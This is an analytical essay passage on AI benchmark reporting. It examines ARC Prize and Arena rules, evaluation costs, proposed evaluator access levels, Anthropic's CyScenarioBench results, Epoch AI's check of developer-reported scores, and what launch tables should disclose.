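But if a laboratory never releases the model, the 30 days never begin. For example, if ARC Prize had tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved the model, ARC Prize would not have had to publish the score. Scores for unreleased models are among the few that could show outsiders how far a laboratory's internal models are ahead of its products.

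ARC Prize takes money from companies whose models it tests, and it announced donations from five AI laboratories towards developing ARC-AGI-3. It discloses its donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and requires board members and staff with a stake in a laboratory to stay out of decisions about that laboratory's tests. A panel of academics reviews its methods but not every result. These measures make favouritism harder, but outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize because nobody else can rerun the hidden tasks. They can, however, watch recordings of the ARC-AGI-3 runs and repeat the tests on the public tasks.

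ARC Prize normally accepts a commercial model only if the provider's API earns more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with that many paying customers has to make its models generally useful rather than tune them for one benchmark. Smaller developers have to use the community leaderboard.

Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, sets stricter conditions for showing a model's score before its release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the provider must let Arena's users try the model and publicly promise general, worldwide access within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it is retested. This rule covers the kind of mismatch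 behind the dispute over Llama 4.

Providers can test unreleased models on Arena anonymously. Arena shares those results only with the provider, which can withdraw the model at any time. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not stop the test and always releases the score.

Arena lets providers test several variants anonymously before choosing one to release, so the chosen variant may have scored highest by chance. A stable rating requires at least 1,000 votes. With that many votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 Elo points. If a provider tested ten equally good variants, the highest rating would be about 17 points too high on average. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the release. These votes correct for luck, but a variant that the provider has tuned to please voters keeps its advantage.

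Arena has also tightened its rules during 2026. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let providers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. By late October, Arena had removed the sentence allowing this and added a requirement that access be worldwide. Models available only to vetted customers do not qualify for the leaderboard.

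### The cost of long agent runs

ARC Prize's policy caps spending on the semi-private tasks at $10,000 per run, with no exceptions. Yet all twelve runs that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791 each.

The listed cost of $26,098 and the $10,000 cap can be consistent if the cap applies to ARC Prize's own spending. ARC Prize calculates published costs from list prices, whatever it actually pays, and accepts free API credits from laboratories, so the run could have cost it less than $10,000. ARC Prize may also have waived the cap for Astra, although its policy does not allow for that.

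ARC Prize has gone over the limit before. In December 2024, François Chollet reported the smaller of o3-preview's two runs as its score within the $10,000 limit and reported the larger run separately (quoted in Willison, 2024). When Claude Opus 4.8 also went over the limit on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize announced that it would introduce a hard maximum per game (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*).

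A $10,000 budget divided evenly among 55 games allows $182 per game. Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game at list prices. A strict $182 limit would have cut at least some games short and could have lowered the score. Customers willing to pay more would not have that limit.

Cost also prevents testers from correcting old results. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize changed its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. Retesting six earlier models would have cost an estimated $40,000, so ARC Prize kept their old scores. All six must have scored below 1.5%, because Opus 4.8 set a record with that score. It is unknown whether the new prompt would have helped them.

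Repeating a test to reduce random error is also expensive, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many runs. Four runs of Astra at max effort in the Standard harness would cost about $104,000 at list prices, which few outside testers can afford for one model and one setting.

Even a tester with enough money may run out of sufficiently difficult tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks. It did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

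### Customer checks and models that change

Testers who can afford a model may still be unable to get access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos if they work on cybersecurity or biomedical research. A company that compares models for office work may not qualify, although Anthropic publishes Mythos scores on general tests. The company can test Fable 5.2 instead, but Fable's safeguards may affect some results.

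A later tester may also find that the model is no longer available. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs keep old versions available to evaluators, because nobody can replicate a test without the same checkpoint. Arena's rules guarantee only 30 days of access after launch. Customers could not rerun the test of o3-preview, because OpenAI released a different model instead.

Silent changes are harder to notice than retirements. A public tester can look for them by running the same tasks at regular intervals with the same harness and effort setting, but detecting small changes takes many tasks. If a model solves about 60% of a benchmark and each run covers 100 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 7 points, so only a drop of about 14 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 5-point drop would take nearly 800 tasks per run.

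The tester should also record the exact model name, the date and every refusal or fallback. Without a record of refusals, readers can mistake a stricter classifier for a weaker checkpoint.

### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the laboratory tells them | Main security cost |
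|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query different checkpoints and versions without safety training, read the private reasoning, switch classifiers on and off | The system prompt, the model's tools, the design and performance of its filters | A dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that refuses nothing |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data, change how it selects words, see the probability of each possible next token | Settings used when the model answers, methods of the laboratory's own tests | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and structure, and leaked ways around the filters could help attackers |
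| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal states, test the classifiers separately | Contents of the training data, design of the harness, full internal test reports | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model or pass trade secrets to competitors |

The proposal allows at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for AL3.

Token probabilities can save evaluators many runs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, while one who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% directly. This works less well for agents, because success on a long task depends on hundreds of steps and on how the tools respond.

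Although the levels are meant for safety tests, they would also help explain the gap between a published score and a product. At AL1, an evaluator could run the same checkpoint with the classifiers on and off to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance, which outsiders otherwise cannot do. AL2 adds the compute settings and the methods behind the laboratory's own tests. Evaluators would see the design of the harness only at AL3.

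A laboratory could disclose much of this without giving anyone white-box access. Effort settings and turn limits reveal little about how a model works, and OpenAI has already published some of its harness instructions in a footnote. A detailed harness is more useful to competitors, so a laboratory might prefer to show it only to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

Charnock and colleagues think laboratories can manage most of the security risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through an API, so the model's parameters never leave the laboratory's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised reading room. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a launch. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the work.

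They consider AL2 within reach of leading laboratories today because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the rest. AL3 is more speculative because no outside evaluator appears to have had white-box access to a closed commercial model. The strongest evidence for its benefits comes from models with downloadable weights.

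### Duties and pledges

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code defines three standards for this. Charnock and colleagues match "best practice" to their level AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3, but acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently.

The 20-day period also allows exceptions. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement, but the code's wording, as miclchen quotes it, is that such a period "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The code came out in July 2025, and none of the later tests in miclchen's list clearly lasted 20 business days. This does not prove that a laboratory broke the code, because other evaluators may have had longer.

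The code's rules on outside evaluation concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. They do not require a laboratory to let outsiders check its score for repairing software or preparing spreadsheets, even if customers choose a product because of that score.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators permanently based at an AI company could track a model across checkpoints and see models that never go on sale, which evaluators with a week of API access cannot do. Both pledges are voluntary. Customers will learn more about the products they buy only if the companies also let these evaluators publish their findings.

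## What a headline result can and cannot show

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory would still have to choose which configuration to report. People use benchmark scores to answer three questions, and each calls for a different choice. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a laboratory's best system can do. A customer wants to know how well a product will do a particular job at a particular price. Researchers and investors often want to know which of two models is better under equal conditions.

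### A configuration for each question

| | Judging danger | Buying a product | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The strongest the laboratory has, released or not | The one on sale | Two models at the same stage of release |
| Compute | As much as a determined attacker could afford | As much as the customer will pay for | The same budget for both, in tokens or money |
| Harness | The best that anyone has built | The customer's own, or the laboratory's app | The same for both, or each laboratory's best |
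| Safeguards | Off, and then on | On, with the customer's own fallback | The same rule for counting refusals |

At max effort on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% in the Standard harness. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, but the lower one should be used for comparisons with other models' results. A customer may get performance close to either score, depending on whether their software keeps the model's reasoning.

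A headline result also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, worked with OpenAI to run Astra on ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success in nine of the ten scenarios (90%). The 90% figure is more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A security team that pays for a single authorised break-in test should expect a 59% chance of success.

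A laboratory can show the performance of both its public and unreleased models in one chart if it labels them clearly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic's chart for the April 2026 release showed Opus 4.7 ahead of OpenAI's and Google's models on several benchmarks but behind Mythos, which the public could not use. Customers could judge the new product by the Opus scores, while the Mythos scores were there for anyone concerned about dangerous capabilities.

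### The CyScenarioBench row in Anthropic's table

Anthropic's benchmark table of November 2026 is harder to read correctly, especially the row for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's staff study real incidents and then build new simulated company networks with similar weaknesses, as *CyScenarioBench* explains. An agent may have to extract a password from a recorded meeting or deceive a simulated employee. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot memorise them, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

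Anthropic lists four scores in this row.

| Entry | Score | Who can use this configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | Vetted organisations, which probably need Red Team Access for attacks of this kind |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5, "without safeguards" | 67.6% | Nobody through ordinary access; customers with Red Team Access come close |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | Approved customers in OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier |

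None of these is a product that any paying customer can use, but the column headings make this easy to miss. The two Mythos scores are in the columns for Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1, and the GPT-6 Cyber score is in the column for GPT-6 Astra, each with the actual model's name beside it. The row has no score for Fable 5.2 itself. A customer without approval should expect Opus 5.5 to score near zero, as it did in Anthropic's test of access levels.

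The soundest comparison is between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1. Both scores come from the same laboratory and presumably from the same tasks, and the same kind of customer can use both models. Mythos 5.2 leads by 14.6 points.

Mythos 5.2 also leads Opus 5.5 by 8.7 points, but Anthropic specifies the safeguards only for Opus. If safeguards stopped any of Mythos 5.2's attempts, its lead without them would be larger.

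Chance could also explain part of the lead. If each score in the table came from 50 attempts, as in the test of access levels, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of up to 9 points, and a lead of 8.7 points could easily be luck. None of Anthropic's three scores is a multiple of 2%, so they are not simple counts of successes out of 50, but the table does not give the number of attempts.

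Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test covers 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. The standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, so chance cannot explain the 8.3-point lead. Help Net Security describes the lead as a 10.2% relative increase. The same results also mean that Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities, which sounds far more impressive.

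The comparison with GPT-6 Cyber is unsound because each lab's scores come from its own set of tasks. Mythos 5.2's lead of 15.3 points might reflect a better model, easier tasks or both. Irregular could measure the difference in difficulty by running one model on both sets.

Scores from the same tasks are easier to interpret. On FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 on the same version. On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. If GPT-6 Cyber's 61% comes from the same tasks as Astra's 59%, the specialised model is only two percentage points better there, although OpenAI claims it beats Astra on most cybersecurity work.

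An accurate headline for Anthropic's row would be "Mythos 5.2, open only to vetted organisations, succeeds in 76% of Anthropic's simulated cyberattacks, up from 62% for Mythos 5.1". The row does not show that Claude is better at hacking than GPT-6, or that a subscriber can now launch such attacks.

### Epoch AI's check of laboratories' own scores

To test whether laboratories exaggerate, Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with its own measurements. For each developer, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed.

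| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
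| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own measurement:

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant. GPT-5's value is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and all eight values are between −1 and 1. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their GPQA scores systematically.

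The study could have missed a small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. The seven scores that developers reported themselves average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could be due to chance or a slight bias.

The test may also be less sensitive than it needed to be. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and for a model that gets 73% right, chance in which questions were included produces a standard error of about 3.2 points. This is almost the same as the error Epoch AI gives for Opus 4.1. But if the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, this chance affected both scores equally. The uncertainty about the difference would then be smaller, and a gap such as Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8 points could be real.

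Choosing one model per developer also left out at least one large disagreement. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

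Epoch AI's experiments suggest that such settings now matter less on this test. When it varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

### Why the result may not hold for agents

In a test like GPQA, the harness only sends the question with four possible answers and finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. An agent's harness does much more, so two testers' harnesses can differ in many more ways.

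Small differences can also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 37% of tasks. If a slightly worse harness lowers that to 98%, it completes only 13%. The same change would lower the score by one percentage point on a test with one step per question. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

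Grok 4 provides direct evidence because it appears in both kinds of comparison. The GPQA score its developer reported was within half a point of Epoch AI's, but its SWE-bench Verified score differed by at least 13 points between a public harness and its developer's own. GPT-5 shows a similar pattern. Its GPQA scores differed by 1.2 points, while changing the harness moved its SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11%.

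Agent tests can also go wrong in ways that a list of questions cannot. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its test machines. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. An agent with web access may also find the answers online unless the tester blocks the right sites.

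For agents, the evidence consists mostly of separate pairs of results, such as Anthropic's and Snorkel AI's conflicting scores on Terminal-Bench-Science. People tend to notice and report pairs that disagree, so the typical difference may be smaller than these pairs suggest. A systematic check would have to choose models by a fixed rule, as Epoch AI did, and run each model twice. It would use the laboratory's own harness to test whether the result can be repeated, and a standard harness to test how much the result depends on the harness.

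Even on GPQA, testers may now agree less often than they did in Epoch AI's sample, because they can count refusals in different ways. In Vals AI's tests, that choice changed Fable 5's score by 37.6 points. None of the eight models in Epoch AI's study is from the 2026 generation with classifiers like Fable 5's, so testers had less reason to disagree about their scores.

### Trend lines and rankings

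Analysts often use an index of many scores to follow progress over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI used it to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older leader rather than come within the margin of error. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

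Epoch AI acknowledges that the true gap may be larger. It can index a model only if enough public results exist, and laboratories do not always release their best models. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score. Open models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests.

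A missing model can noticeably change such an average. Suppose an unindexed model had been 5 points ahead of the best indexed one for the last 52 of the study's 148 days, from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 28 May. The average gap would then have been about 1.8 points larger (5 × 52/148).

Whether leaving out unreleased models matters depends on the question. A company choosing between an open model and a closed one needs to know how far the open model trails the best model it can buy, so leaving them out is correct. A government that wants to know when criminals will be able to download today's most dangerous abilities needs to know how far open models trail the best model in any laboratory, released or not.

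The choice of date has a similar effect. General users first got access to a model of Mythos Preview's class 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A trend line based on announcement dates therefore shows progress about two months before customers experienced it, which is half the estimated lag for open models.

An index can also hide differences within one model. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 has the same value, 158.22, whether it runs without reasoning, at low effort or at xhigh effort. The value describes the model in general, and a customer who buys low effort should not expect xhigh performance.

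#### A leader that customers cannot buy

Claude Mythos Preview ranked first of seven models, with a score of 0.831, on LLM Stats' *CyberGym Leaderboard*, which covers security tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic never put this model on general sale, so the score presumably came from Anthropic. Most readers could not buy the model or repeat its test, though they could do both for the lower-ranked models.

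Outsiders had other evidence about Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the model was a major advance in turning known faults into working attacks. These findings make a high rank on CyberGym plausible but do not confirm the score of 0.831.

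No independent evaluations of the next version, Mythos 5, were available when *Behold Mythos!* appeared in June 2026, but Artificial Analysis had already tested Fable 5, the public version of the same model with stricter safeguards. Fable 5's results supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5 in office work and ordinary coding. They were of little use for checking its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, which customers would most want to verify, because the safeguards intervened in those areas.

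Epoch AI avoids this problem in its own tests by listing only models it can run itself, which excludes models that a laboratory uses only internally. It also publishes its settings and, for most of these tests, a log of every answer. A ranking that includes internal models could list them separately or mark the scores that only the developer has measured.

Rankings of generally available models can also be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode at xhigh effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1% at medium effort. Because the effort settings differ, these scores do not show which model is better with equal computation. On the office-work test AA-Briefcase, the order depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the grading rubric, but Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785.

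### What a report should state

Ten details would let readers judge what a score can show. Anthropic gives only some of them for CyScenarioBench in its table and notes. It refers readers to the system card for its methods, but people who see only the table will not see them. For each of the ten details, at least one organisation already has a practice that others could copy.

| Detail | Anthropic's CyScenarioBench row | Existing practice |
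|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Product names | Arena makes providers confirm that the tested and released models are identical |
| Reasoning effort | Highest available | OpenAI showed results at several effort levels for GPT-5.6 |
| Attempts | Not given | Epoch AI reports how often it runs each test, usually 16 times for GPQA Diamond |
| Harness | Not given | ARC Prize labels its Astra results by harness |
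| Safeguards | Off for Opus 5.5, not given for the others | Anthropic published Opus 5.5's results at three levels of access |
| Share of tasks sent to a fallback | Not given | Artificial Analysis reported about 8% for Fable 5 |
| Cost | Price per token, not the cost of the test | ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run |
| Who ran the test | Not given | Epoch AI separates its own results from those it collects |
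| Who can use the configuration | Vetted organisations, for Mythos | Arena requires worldwide public access |
| Available from | No date | Arena requires release within two weeks of the score |

Recent proposals for better reporting cover parts of this list. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2026 that nobody should compare agents without disclosing the harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's broader audit, from the same year, included cost. The EU's 2025 code of practice is less helpful to customers because it deals with evaluations of systemic risks.

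Researchers who want to repeat a test need to know the checkpoint, effort setting, number of attempts and harness. Buyers also need to know whether and when they can get the same configuration. That information would fit on one line of a launch table. A laboratory that wants to keep its harness confidential could at least state whether it used its own or a public one.

Even an older model's score can depend on which checkpoint was tested. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. A reader who compares two cards could mistake such a difference for a change in the test.

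#### Maximum scores and danger

Laboratories can object that the highest score is the right one to publish because it shows how dangerous a model could be. An attacker might steal the model, get around its safeguards or build a better harness. If a laboratory reported only what ordinary customers can do with the model, governments and companies might prepare too late. A test meant to judge danger should therefore use high effort, many attempts and no safeguards.

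There is good reason to measure an agent's maximum capability, but the score should be labelled as a maximum. A customer who mistakes it for the product's performance may pay for work the product will refuse to do. A high score with the safeguards off also does not show how easily the public could misuse the product. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards and had no successes in 50 attempts with safeguards on and without approval. A government needs the first result to plan for theft of the model and the second to judge misuse by ordinary customers. It also needs tests in which skilled people try to get around the safeguards, because a simple run does not show how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

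A model may be able to score higher than its best published result. If ARC Prize had published only Astra's Standard result on ARC-AGI-3, readers could have assumed it was the best the model could do.

Cost also affects danger, since more attackers can afford a cheap attack than an expensive one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a curve of scores across effort levels, which is useful because it includes both the maximum score and how much reasoning the model needs to reach it. With prices added, safety researchers could estimate who could afford an attack, and customers could find the score for the effort level they plan to buy.
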